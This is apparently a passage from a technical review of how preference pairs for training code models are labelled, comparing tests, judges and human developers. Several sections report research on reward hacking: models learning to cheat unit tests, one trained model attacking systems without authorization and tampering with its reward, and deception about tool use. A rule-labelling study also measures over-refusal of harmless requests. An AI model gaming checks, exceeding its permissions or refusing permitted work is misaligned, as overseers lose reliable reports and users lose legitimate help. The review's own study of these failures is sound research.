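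OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of all public tasks), and teams of five engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. This audit did cover false passes. For 9.4% of the tasks, engineers most often named low test coverage as the main fault, compared with 4.1% for the agents, so the engineers were better at noticing what the tests left out, or at least readier to report it.

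The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks. If at least 27.4% are broken, those models must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 8% of the set. A forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reports an independent audit of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of cases impossible to solve. OpenAI's figures are higher partly because they include tasks with low coverage, which are broken but easy to pass. Without those tasks, OpenAI's figures fall to roughly 23% to 25%.

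Both sets were made to evaluate models, so these percentages are not the error rate of any training set. They show that good tests are hard to write, even for a benchmark that experts have checked. The tests in a training set of tens of thousands of problems are usually checked much less.

### How DPO copes with wrong labels

The weight in DPO's gradient gives reversed pairs a large influence. Suppose a model has learned to prefer correct programs of some kind by a margin of 3. Another correctly labelled pair of that kind has a weight of 0.05. A reversed pair has a margin of −3 and a weight of 0.95, so it pushes the model about 20 times as hard, but in the wrong direction.

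*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends IPO for noisy labels on the grounds that a mislabelled pair has only a bounded influence. IPO does limit the target margin for a mislabelled pair, but the gradient of its squared loss grows without limit as the pair gets further from that target. In DPO, the weight on a pair's gradient never exceeds 1. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether IPO handles wrong labels better than DPO.

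Results from Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, seem to favour IPO over DPO when labels are noisy. They trained a small classifier on 500 human-labelled pairs and used it to label up to 50,000 more. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations, the classifier agreed with the human labels only about 60% of the time. They then compared models trained on the classifier's labels with models trained on the original ones. The models trained on the classifier's labels won or tied in 33% to 39% of comparisons when DPO was used for training, and in 55% to 94% when IPO was used.

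However, the experiment also included models trained on random labels. On the other two datasets, the IPO model trained on random labels beat the one trained on the classifier's labels in all ten comparisons. With DPO, the model trained on the classifier's labels won nine of ten. IPO may have seemed tolerant of bad labels partly because it made little use of good ones. The experiment more clearly supports label smoothing, a variant of DPO that treats each label as having a fixed chance of being wrong. Label smoothing raised the rate of wins and ties for the model trained on noisy labels from 37% to 67%, although more than half of that gain was in ties.

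Flipping labels deliberately gives a cleaner test of how wrong labels affect training. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) flipped 5% to 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback by swapping the chosen and rejected answers. They compared six modified versions of DPO with ordinary DPO trained on the clean labels, using a set of general questions. With 5% of the labels flipped, five of the six won 47% to 56% of comparisons. With 30% flipped, four won only 27% to 39%, while ROPO, which filters out suspicious pairs, won 57% and the paper's own method, PLC-DPO, won 62%. PLC-DPO had won 67% with no labels flipped, so most of its lead over ordinary DPO did not come from correcting flipped labels. The test set also seems to have had only 80 questions, so differences of a few points are meaningless.

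PLC-DPO uses the model's current margin to estimate whether each label is right, reversed or uninformative. It trains normally on pairs with right labels, in the opposite direction on pairs with reversed labels, and towards a margin of zero on uninformative pairs. Uninformative pairs are the most common error in the table of invented rates, so another experiment by Cho and colleagues is more relevant to checkers. When they replaced up to 30% of the pairs with pairs of equally good answers, PLC-DPO's lead over DPO on the same data grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points. However, the method relies on the model's margin to detect wrong labels, so it cannot correct an error that the model shares with the checker.

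Other studies disagree about which remedy is best. In *CompassDPO* (2026), which flipped labels in a safety dataset, Dr.DPO was the strongest existing method, but its performance was among those that fell most in the experiment by Cho and colleagues. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives less weight to pairs whose labels look flipped. Its model won 53.4% of comparisons with clean-label DPO when 10% of the labels were flipped and 55.1% when 30% were. The difference is probably noise, since extra errors are unlikely to have helped, but the method did not get worse.

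Nearly all these experiments used random flips, whereas a checker makes the same mistake on the same kind of output. This could matter because, in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), a correction that worked well for random flips did not work when an attacker chose which labels to flip. The correction assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong. A checker's errors break the same assumption, even though nobody chooses them to do damage. The safest course is therefore to find the faulty tests, since no loss function has been shown to compensate for them.

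### Learning to pass without solving the task

Label noise is error that is already in the data. Reward hacking makes errors more frequent during training, because outputs that wrongly pass earn the same reward as correct ones and the model learns to produce more of them. A false-pass rate measured before training can therefore greatly underestimate the rate at the end.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment for measuring whether a model earns its reward without doing the task. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it is rewarded if its answer passes the tests. It can pass them without solving the puzzle, so a separate exact check, which doesn't affect the reward, is used to determine whether the puzzle was solved.

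The researchers first had OpenAI's o4-mini write about 16,000 solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. About 1.2% of those were cheats, which o4-mini had produced on its own when it could not find an answer. They used the solutions for supervised fine-tuning and then trained with GRPO, rewarding only solutions that passed the tests. Two of eight models learned to cheat without the fine-tuning, and others did too after it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly ever cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but by the end it cheated on 96% of problems. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero throughout.

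Builders also select chosen outputs for DPO by keeping only those that pass, so a similar share of cheats could enter a preference dataset. The cheats are likely to be concentrated on hard problems, where honest passes are scarce. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) observed eight coding models on 20 tasks and found that more models tended to attempt cheating on the harder tasks. It identified hard tasks by a wide spread in rewards, meaning that the models sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, and such tasks also yield the most preference pairs.

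Models do not always learn to cheat. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that, across many variations of reinforcement learning on coding tasks, Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to cheat very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for ways to do it. Six models in *Countdown-Code* also did not cheat without fine-tuning. These results suggest that smaller models often fail to discover a cheat by themselves, but a few examples in the training data can teach them one.

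A long program can pass its visible tests and still be faulty, even if the agent that wrote it did not deliberately cheat. *SpecBench* (2026) has 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests exercise each feature separately, and held-out tests combine the features. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between visible and held-out pass rates grew by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size. *SpecBench* calls this gap reward hacking. Khalifa and colleagues argue that an ordinary mistake can also pass visible tests and fail hidden ones, so the gap alone does not reveal the cause. The cause hardly matters for labelling preference pairs, because the visible tests give the wrong label in both cases.

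### Does cheating spread to other behaviour?

In *Countdown-Code*, the cheating spread to other programming tasks. Among solutions to HumanEval problems that passed the visible tests, the share that a language-model judge identified as cheats rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For Qwen3-8B, the share was 3% after supervised fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning, so most of the increase came during reinforcement learning. The cheats differed in form from those in the puzzles, and Khalifa and colleagues infer that the models had learned a general tendency to pursue the reward rather than one particular trick. The judge's agreement with people was moderate to substantial, so the exact rates are uncertain.

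Evidence is mixed on whether learning to cheat at programming affects a model's behaviour elsewhere. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that had learned to cheat on unit tests during reinforcement learning. The model became more deceptive about its use of tools as training went on, while a comparison model became less deceptive. But a version of GPT-4o that cheated scored 0% on the main measure of harmful behaviour, the same as its baseline.

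*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment with more serious effects. Anthropic researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus in 80 real training environments that they knew were open to cheating. In simulations, the trained model carried out unauthorized attacks on computer systems to obtain answers and was willing to tamper with its own reward. Before this training, the model never attempted such attacks. The trained model behaved well when a test had no obvious grader, and the researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or sabotage research. The misbehaviour seems to have spread widely but to depend on the presence of a grader.

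Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking is a plausible cause of recent incidents in which AI agents attacked outside systems. Comparing the model with an earlier version does not separate the effect of cheating from the effect of so much reinforcement learning. Training a second copy for the same length of time in repaired environments would separate the two effects.

### Fixed pairs and the risk of reward hacking

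All these results come from reinforcement learning, in some cases after supervised fine-tuning. None of the studies trained a model with DPO on pairs that contained cheats, so what follows is inferred from how DPO works.

Offline DPO should limit the problem in one respect, because the pairs contain only cheats that the original model produced. If the model produces a new cheat during training, no program labels it, so it isn't rewarded. Suppose that out of 100 outputs, one is a cheat that passes, 30 are honest solutions that pass, and 69 are honest attempts that fail. The cheat is then the chosen output in about 3% of randomly drawn pairs, and that share stays fixed throughout training. The share can grow in online training, where cheats would make up a quarter of the chosen outputs if they became ten times as common while honest passes stayed at 30.

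A cheat that always passes the check is the chosen output in every pair where it appears, while honest attempts that fail are rejected. On problems where the model cannot distinguish right solutions from wrong ones, cheating may be the clearest difference between chosen and rejected outputs, and so the easiest for DPO to learn.

After supervised fine-tuning on fixed data, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct seemed not to cheat on the puzzles, and the cheating appeared only during reinforcement learning. If cheats in DPO pairs have a similar delayed effect, a test straight after DPO could miss it in models such as Olmo 3, which are then trained by reinforcement learning with programs that check their answers. Repeating the *Countdown-Code* experiment with DPO in place of supervised fine-tuning would test this and take little compute.

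### Filtering, hidden tests and audits

An advantage of fixed pairs is that the builder can inspect them all before training. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheats before supervised fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly cheated during reinforcement learning and solved about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of any defence they tried. Reducing the reward for detected cheats also worked while preserving the model's ability, and it lowered cheating on HumanEval from 38% to 15%. Telling the model in the prompt not to interfere with the tests reduced cheating too, but the stricter version of this instruction cut the share of puzzles the model really solved to zero.

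For preference pairs, the equivalent filter removes cheats from the chosen outputs. A builder could also use the cheats as rejected outputs, though nobody in these studies tried it. Both steps require recognizing cheats, which is simple in a number puzzle and much harder in ordinary code.

Hidden tests are the usual remedy, but the evidence that they help varies by task. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, gave agents short competition problems in an environment where cheating was easy, and compared ways of detecting it with human review. A language-model judge was highly effective in clear cases, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. In *SpecBench*, hidden tests exposed large failures that the visible tests had missed. A judge that reads the code can recognize an obvious cheat, but it may miss a kernel that fails when its features interact, because the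 code can look like a real attempt at the task. A builder who labels pairs with hidden tests also needs to hold back a separate set for evaluation, because training selects for whatever passes the labelling tests.

Combining several checkers can remove many wrong labels if the builder discards the programs on which they disagree. In the first row of the table, a single checker with error rates of 10% each way labels 81% of pairs correctly. Suppose a second checker is equally good and makes its mistakes independently. If the builder takes chosen programs only from those that pass both checks and rejected programs only from those that fail both, the share rises to 98%, and 18% of the programs are discarded. Two test suites written by the same model would help much less, because many of the model's misunderstandings would affect both. Tests and a judge that reads the code, the combination used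 in *EvilGenie*, are more likely to make mistakes on different programs.

People can check a sample of the labels by hand, but a small sample easily misses a rare fault. If 1.2% of the chosen outputs are cheats, a random sample of 100 has a 30% chance of containing none, and a sample of about 250 reduces that chance to 5%. Sampling mainly from problems with few passes should find cheats sooner. Reviewers also make mistakes. Each task in SWE-bench Verified had passed review by three experts, but engineers found most of the flaws only when they returned to the tasks that a strong model kept failing. Reviewers can therefore look for false fails among problems that a good model repeatedly fails, and for false passes among hard problems that a weak model passes.

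Examining the finished model is a poor substitute for checking the labels. Ordinary behavioural tests gave little sign of how Qi and colleagues' model would act when a grader was present. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits had not revealed the risk of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added tests for that behaviour and is repairing or removing the training environments that reward it.

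## Comparison with human-labelled preferences

People can label almost any pair of outputs, including the many that no program can check. But they are slow, expensive and inconsistent, and on some questions about code they do worse than a cheap program. The two kinds of label are hard to compare fairly because most studies let either a program or a group of people decide which answer is right, and either choice favours one kind of label.

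### Developers and programs on the same pairs

The most detailed comparison for code comes from Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (a different group from the one behind *ChessArena*). They built CodePrefBench, a set of 1,364 tasks. Each task has a request and two programs, one of which is better. For three of the four categories, a program supplied the answer key:

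| Category | Pairs | The two programs | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 660 | A human-written solution and a language model's failed attempt | Test suites |
| Efficiency | 352 | Two correct solutions that differ clearly in speed | Number of processor instructions |
| Security | 207 | Code that a scanner flagged and GPT-4o's repair of it | Static security scanner |
| Developer preference | 145 | Two solutions by DeepSeek V2 | Agreement among three developers |

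The researchers recruited 18 software developers, nearly all with more than two years of programming experience. Three of them labelled each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human answer. A vote that the two programs were equal earned half a point. The developers scored 84.9% on correctness, 74.9% on efficiency and 59.7% on security.

Half points make the last figure look worse than it is. The paper also gives the share of undecided pairs, and the rest follows by arithmetic:

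| Category | Right program chosen | Undecided | Wrong program chosen | Right when they chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 93% |
| Efficiency | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 78% |
| Security | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% | 87% |

When judging security, the developers picked the flagged program in only about seven of 207 pairs and saw no difference in three quarters of the pairs. Someone building a preference dataset would lose those pairs. The efficiency errors are more serious, because the developers chose the slower program in almost one pair in five, and each of those pairs would train a model to prefer slower code. Asking the developers how sure they were would not have helped much, since none of them reported low confidence in any of the three categories.

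The developers could not have outscored the programs, because their answers were scored against the programs' labels. This matters little for correctness, where one solution had failed a test and the other was a reference solution written by a person. The security labels are less reliable, because scanners flag some code that is safe in its context. A developer who noticed this and rated the two code samples equal would have received half a point for a good answer. Liu and colleagues also kept only clear-cut pairs, so the developers were not tested on cases where the program's label was close to a guess.

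The same benchmark tested language models as judges. The best scored 68.9% on correctness, well below the developers, and 99.5% on security. Those models date from 2024, so the scores are now only of historical interest.

### Cost, coverage and consistency

A developer took 7.8 minutes on average to judge a pair, and about nine minutes to judge one for efficiency or security. Three developers together spent 23.4 minutes on each pair, which Liu and colleagues priced at $6.10 using California's minimum wage. Experienced programmers usually earn much more, so the real cost would be higher. The 114,000 pairs in CodeDPO cost about $80 to generate and label. At $6.10 each, human labels for the same pairs would cost nearly $700,000.

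Human labels can cost less than this. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) estimates that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, or less than a cent each. The labellers compared short clips of an agent moving or playing a video game, which takes a few seconds, whereas reading two programs closely enough to find a bug takes minutes. Labelling by program therefore saves the most money on the tasks that people find hardest to judge.

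Automatic labelling brings savings only after somebody has built the check. Liu and colleagues list the obstacles to running arbitrary code: it may be incomplete, it may need a particular graphics processor or exact versions of other software, and these requirements can't always be inferred from the code. A developer can read two versions of a 20-line fragment of a larger program and say which looks better, but a test suite can't run without the rest of the program.

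Programs label pairs more consistently than people do, except when the label depends on measured speed. For the developer-preference category, Liu and colleagues started with one pair for each of 309 tasks and kept only the pairs on which the three developers' answers did not conflict. That left 145, although some of the others may have been removed because they were ties, not because the developers disagreed.

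Disagreement is at least as common with ordinary text. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four continuations or summaries, so guessing would produce 25% agreement. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. They agreed with their hired labellers 46% of the time on summaries of online posts and 38% of the time when choosing the most positive continuation.

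Human labellers sometimes disagree about which of two outputs is better. Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness, but some of it indicates that the outputs are about equally good. A checking program gives the same verdict on a pair every time, so its verdicts can't indicate this.

### What developers want from code

Programs miss most of what makes one working program nicer to use than another. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, studied choices that developers had made during their own work, in three settings:

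- **Completion:** an editor offered two ways to fill a gap in the file, and the developer inserted one.
- **Editing:** the developer highlighted some code, described a change and picked one of two results.
- **Chat:** the developer asked a question and chose between two replies.

One study compared about 500 choices in each setting with the verdicts of 13 automated judges. These judges were language models and reward models, not compilers or tests, so the study does not measure checking programs directly. It is useful here because it describes what developers care about.

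To find which criteria each judge values more than developers do, the researchers first had a language model list how the paired outputs differed, and added criteria from human annotators. A language model then marked which output in each pair did better on each criterion. Finally, the researchers fitted one statistical model to the developers' choices and one to each judge's choices, and compared the weights.

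The judges and the developers differed significantly on eight criteria. In completion, the judges put too much weight on whether the code was functionally and logically correct and too little on whether it was explicit and clear. They also undervalued clarity in edits. In chat, they favoured long explanations, while the developers preferred shorter replies that took account of the details of their problem.

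In one example, two completions of a function that processes a list of daily stock prices use the same method, but one writes out the first day's result before the loop and the other handles it inside the loop. The developer chose the first version. Of the eight judges whose answer did not depend on the order of the options, five chose the second. If both versions are correct, a test suite would score them equally. A program that ranks shorter code higher would choose the version the developer rejected.

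Mittal and colleagues group their criteria into 16 themes. A parser, type checker, test suite, timer or linter (a program that checks style) could measure perhaps seven of them, at least roughly, including correctness, efficiency, formatting and length. These programs do not measure whether the code is clear, fits the user's purpose or shows knowledge of the user's field. They also do not measure the tone of a reply, or whether it meets a requirement that the user assumed but did not write down.

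Code comments exist for human readers and don't affect test results. Liu and colleagues removed them by default when they evaluated correctness, efficiency and security, because comments should not change the answer. When they put the comments back, two small judge models trained without them became less accurate at identifying the correct program, falling from 63.0% to 59.1% and from 59.5% to 53.3%. The researchers suspect that confident comments make faulty code look right. Labels based on tests avoid this problem, but they also give a model no reason to write helpful comments.

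A human label can also miss the user's intentions if it comes from someone else. A hired labeller, like a test suite, lacks the context of the project behind a request. In the study by Mittal and colleagues, a majority of annotators agreed with the original developer's choice 83.3% of the time for completions, 70.0% for chat and 66.7% for edits. Each figure comes from only 30 examples, so the true rates could easily be 15 points higher or lower.

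### Six measurable stand-ins for taste

One response to this problem is to choose a measurable property that developers are presumed to like and have a program label pairs by it. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) did this for six properties. No people labelled the pairs, despite the title. The researchers collected solutions to programming problems from human programmers and from three models with 32 to 34 billion parameters, then built a separate set of pairs for each property.

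Six smaller models were trained in three ways: supervised fine-tuning on the chosen programs, DPO on the pairs, and fine-tuning followed by DPO. The scores below are for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. The first row gives the share of 500 test problems for which at least one of five attempts passed all the tests. The other rows, except security, count a problem only if such an attempt also had the desired property. Security is the share of secure outputs on a security benchmark.

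| Property | What decided the label | Pairs | Before | Fine-tuning | DPO | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Scores based on tests | 3,868 | 20.8% | 27.0% | 25.4% | 25.8% |
| Security | Vulnerabilities added on purpose | 3,145 | 70.2% | 86.8% | 71.9% | 86.4% |
| Clean style | Pylint, a linter for Python | 9,077 | 18.0% | 23.6% | 23.0% | 22.6% |
| Efficiency | Number of processor instructions | 3,358 | 18.4% | 18.4% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
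| Simplicity | Number of independent paths through the program | 3,392 | 6.6% | 22.8% | 18.6% | 20.4% |
| Conciseness | Number of tokens | 3,349 | 11.4% | 17.0% | 16.2% | 18.2% |

To make the security labels, the researchers added a weakness to a sound program, so they knew which of the two versions was worse without relying on a scanner.

Yin and colleagues expect fine-tuning to be enough for properties such as correctness, where a program can confirm that a solution is as good as it needs to be. They expect DPO after fine-tuning to help the model go beyond its examples on properties such as speed, where a better solution might always exist. The correctness results support the first prediction well, since adding DPO after fine-tuning lowered the score of five models and left the sixth unchanged.

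Support for the second half is mixed. Across efficiency, simplicity and conciseness, adding DPO raised nine of the 18 main scores and lowered the other nine. A narrower measure, the share of correct programs that had the desired property, rose in 14 of 18 cases. DPO thus seems to have strengthened the property but sometimes reduced correctness. As with CodeDPO, fine-tuning probably did well in good part because the chosen programs came from people and much larger models.

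Before training, 43.3% of the correct programs that Qwen2.5-Coder 7B wrote were shorter than the dataset's own solution. After fine-tuning and DPO, 97.7% were. The labels clearly taught the model to write shorter programs, but whether developers would like those programs matters more for the comparison with human labels. The shortest of a large pool of correct programs may well be a dense one-liner, and the developer in the stock-price example preferred an extra line that made the code easier to follow. Nobody asked developers to compare programs from before and after this training, which would be an easy way to find out which they prefer.

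### Human and synthetic comparisons in reinforcement learning

Christiano and colleagues come closer to a controlled comparison, although they trained game-playing and simulated robotic agents, not language models, and used reinforcement learning, not DPO. In each run, a labeller compared pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour, and the agent then trained with a reward model fitted to these comparisons. The labeller was a person in some runs and, in others, a program that preferred the clip with the higher true score from the game or simulator. The agent never received the true score, so the two kinds of run differed mainly in the labeller.

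Labels from a program usually worked slightly better than human labels. According to vitalab's 2024 reading notes on *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, human labels on the robotic tasks were between half as efficient and equally efficient compared with synthetic ones. Agents trained on 1,400 synthetic comparisons did slightly better than agents trained directly on the true score, perhaps because the learned reward was easier to follow.

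The Atari games show a similar pattern. mugoh's notes, *Learning from Human Preferences*, report that on most games human labels did slightly worse than the same number of synthetic labels, and compared more favourably with a synthetic set 40% smaller. Labelling errors and inconsistency are the likely reasons. The method failed on Qbert because people found the short clips hard to judge, whereas a program can label them by reading the score.

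The program also had an advantage in the scoring, since the researchers measured success by the same score that produced its labels. Ziegler and colleagues had people judge the results instead, and human labels did better. They trained two versions of GPT-2, an early language model with 774 million parameters, to continue passages from books in a positive tone. One version learned from 5,000 human choices, and the other was trained to score well on a classifier that had learned to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. People preferred the version trained on human choices 77% to 23%.

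The classifier is a trained network rather than a checker, and both versions used reinforcement learning. The classifier may also have learned to recognise how satisfied customers write, which is a poor guide to whether a passage in a novel is cheerful. Ziegler and colleagues warn against reading too much into such results. The same company supplied the labellers for training and evaluation, so a model that had learned those labellers' particular tastes would score well without being better for anyone else.

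The two experiments suggest that each kind of label works best for the goal it was drawn from. Program labels would therefore be better when the real goal is to win the game or pass the tests, and human labels when the goal is to please readers and the program measures only something related to that.

### The missing direct test for DPO

No published study appears to have trained one model with DPO on the same pairs twice, once with human labels and once with labels from an engine, compiler or test suite. The comparison therefore has to be indirect, and the available results are hard to compare.

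In *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024), a typical study of human-labelled preferences, a model with 7 billion parameters wrote several responses to requests from ten kinds of task. Human assessors marked a better and a worse response for each request, producing about 11,000 pairs. After DPO, the model won a side-by-side comparison with its earlier version by 64 to 36. Miao and colleagues used about 3,000 pairs labelled by tests, and their strongest model gained 4.9 points on HumanEval. Both kinds of label can therefore work, but the studies give little evidence about which works better because they differ in the model, the tasks and the measure of success.

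Researchers could run the missing experiment with existing tools. They would have developers and a test suite label the same few thousand pairs of programs, then train one copy of a model on each set of labels. They would need to evaluate both copies with hidden tests and a new group of developers, because either evaluation alone would favour the copy trained on similar labels. Only pairs that the two sources label differently can cause a difference between the copies, so the researchers would want to report how many labels differed and why.

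Some studies have compared other kinds of labeller with people. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) describes earlier work in which reinforcement learning from a language model's preferences did about as well as learning from human preferences on summarization and dialogue. The paper's own study comes close to the comparison needed for DPO, but it uses a language-model judge instead of human labels.

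### Rules for labelling safety preferences

Lyu and Rahmani wanted labels for requests that a model might need to refuse. No compiler can decide such cases, and the reasons behind a person's or a language model's verdict are hard to inspect. Their method splits the decision into steps:

1. Llama-3.3-70B, a language model, answers fixed questions about the request. It names the topic and says, for example, whether the user wants to learn about a subject or is asking for step-by-step instructions.
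2. The same model answers fixed questions about each response, such as whether it is a refusal and whether it contains useful information.
3. Eight hand-written rules turn these answers into one of five verdicts.
4. A fixed ranking of the verdicts decides which response is chosen. From best to worst, it runs: helpful answer, justified refusal, partial answer, unjustified refusal, harmful answer.

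In one pair, the user asks for examples of dull and entertaining advertisements by lawyers. One response discusses them and the other declines. Because the topic is harmless, the first counts as a helpful answer under the rules and the second as an unjustified refusal, so the first is chosen. Anyone who disagrees with the label can identify the step that went wrong.

The last two steps are mechanical. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, confirmed that no two rules with different verdicts can apply to the same case. Of the 5,120 possible combinations of answers, 476 fall under no rule and get no label.

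The first two steps still depend on a language model, so six people checked them by answering the same questions about 200 requests. Llama's answer matched their most common answer in 93.7% of the usable cases on whether the user was asking how to do something, but in only 76.4% on whether the user wanted explicit steps. In all 43 errors on the second question, Llama answered yes and the raters' most common answer was no.

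A single error of this kind can reverse a preference pair. Suppose a student asks a general question about how a dangerous chemical works. The rules label an answer helpful and a refusal unjustified, so the answer is chosen. If Llama misclassifies the question as a request for step-by-step instructions, the rules label the answer harmful and the refusal justified, so the refusal is chosen. The rules use the same classification for both responses, so the error affects every pair built from that request.

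The outright failures also clustered in one subject. Llama gave no usable answer for eight of the 200 requests, all of them among the 22 harmful requests about self-harm, and wrote a message of support instead of filling in the form. That is a kind response to a person in distress, but it leaves a gap in the training data on the subject where labels matter most. The raters did not check Llama's answers about the responses or any finished label, so the accuracy of the labels as a whole is unknown.

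For the comparison with a judge, Lyu and Rahmani took 443 pairs and labelled them a second time by asking Llama directly for a verdict on each response. The two sets of labels agreed on 350 pairs and were opposite on 93. They then trained copies of Gemma-4-12B with DPO on each set, five times with different random seeds:

| Labels | Refused harmless requests | Refused toxic requests |
|---|---|---|
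| Rules | 40.5% | 85.0% |
| Judge | 45.6% | 84.8% |

The copies trained on the rules' labels refused fewer harmless requests that resembled unsafe ones, and the difference held across the five seeds. The difference on toxic requests was too small to detect. The rules had also selected the pairs, which may have favoured the rules' labels, and a simple pattern matcher counted the refusals without checking the quality of the other answers. The table does not show whether either set of labels improved the original model. Having people label the same 443 pairs and training a third set of copies on those labels would be a small addition and would provide a human comparison that this field lacks.

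### Dividing the work between people and programs

A sensible way to label code preferences is to use programs wherever they can do the job and people for the rest. The developers in CodePrefBench spent nearly seven minutes each on correctness, which a good test suite can check better in seconds. Suppose a model writes eight programs and three of them pass. The tests provide 15 pairs of a passing and a failing program. Developers then need to compare only the three that passed, which the tests can't rank, and can choose between them by how clear the code is.

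Standard DPO ignores how much each preference matters, so in a mixture of the two sets, the tidiness pairs could dominate training if they greatly outnumber the others. An offset or a limit on the number of tidiness pairs would reduce that risk, although none of these studies tested either remedy on such a mixture.

Human preferences can also be taken from programmers' ordinary work, since the revised version of a piece of code is usually better than the old one. Liu and colleagues started with about 22,000 revisions and had a language model discard the trivial ones and rewrite the rest as preference pairs, which left 20,641 pairs. They used these to train models that judge code rather than write it. One judge did better on efficiency when trained on the revisions than when trained on pairs in which one language model corrected another (79.3% compared with 70.5%), but worse on correctness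 (54.5% compared with 59.8%). The method needs no paid labellers, but it assumes that the programmer's change was an improvement.

Where people must label preferences, a checker could first remove the responses that plainly fail. People could then compare only the most informative of the remaining pairs, as Han and colleagues propose.

In all of these designs, people choose the objective. They write the tests, set the gap in winning chances that makes one chess move count as better, or decide that fewer tokens make better code. In the safety example, Lyu and Rahmani decided that a justified refusal should rank below a helpful answer and above a partial one. Their solver can show that the rules are consistent, but not that the ranking is right.

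Researchers who use human labellers make the same kind of decision when they write the labelling instructions. Ziegler and colleagues told their labellers to penalize inaccurate summaries but did not tell them to penalize copying. After training on 60,000 human labels, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. The labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones, possibly because some labellers treated copied text as a quick sign of accuracy.
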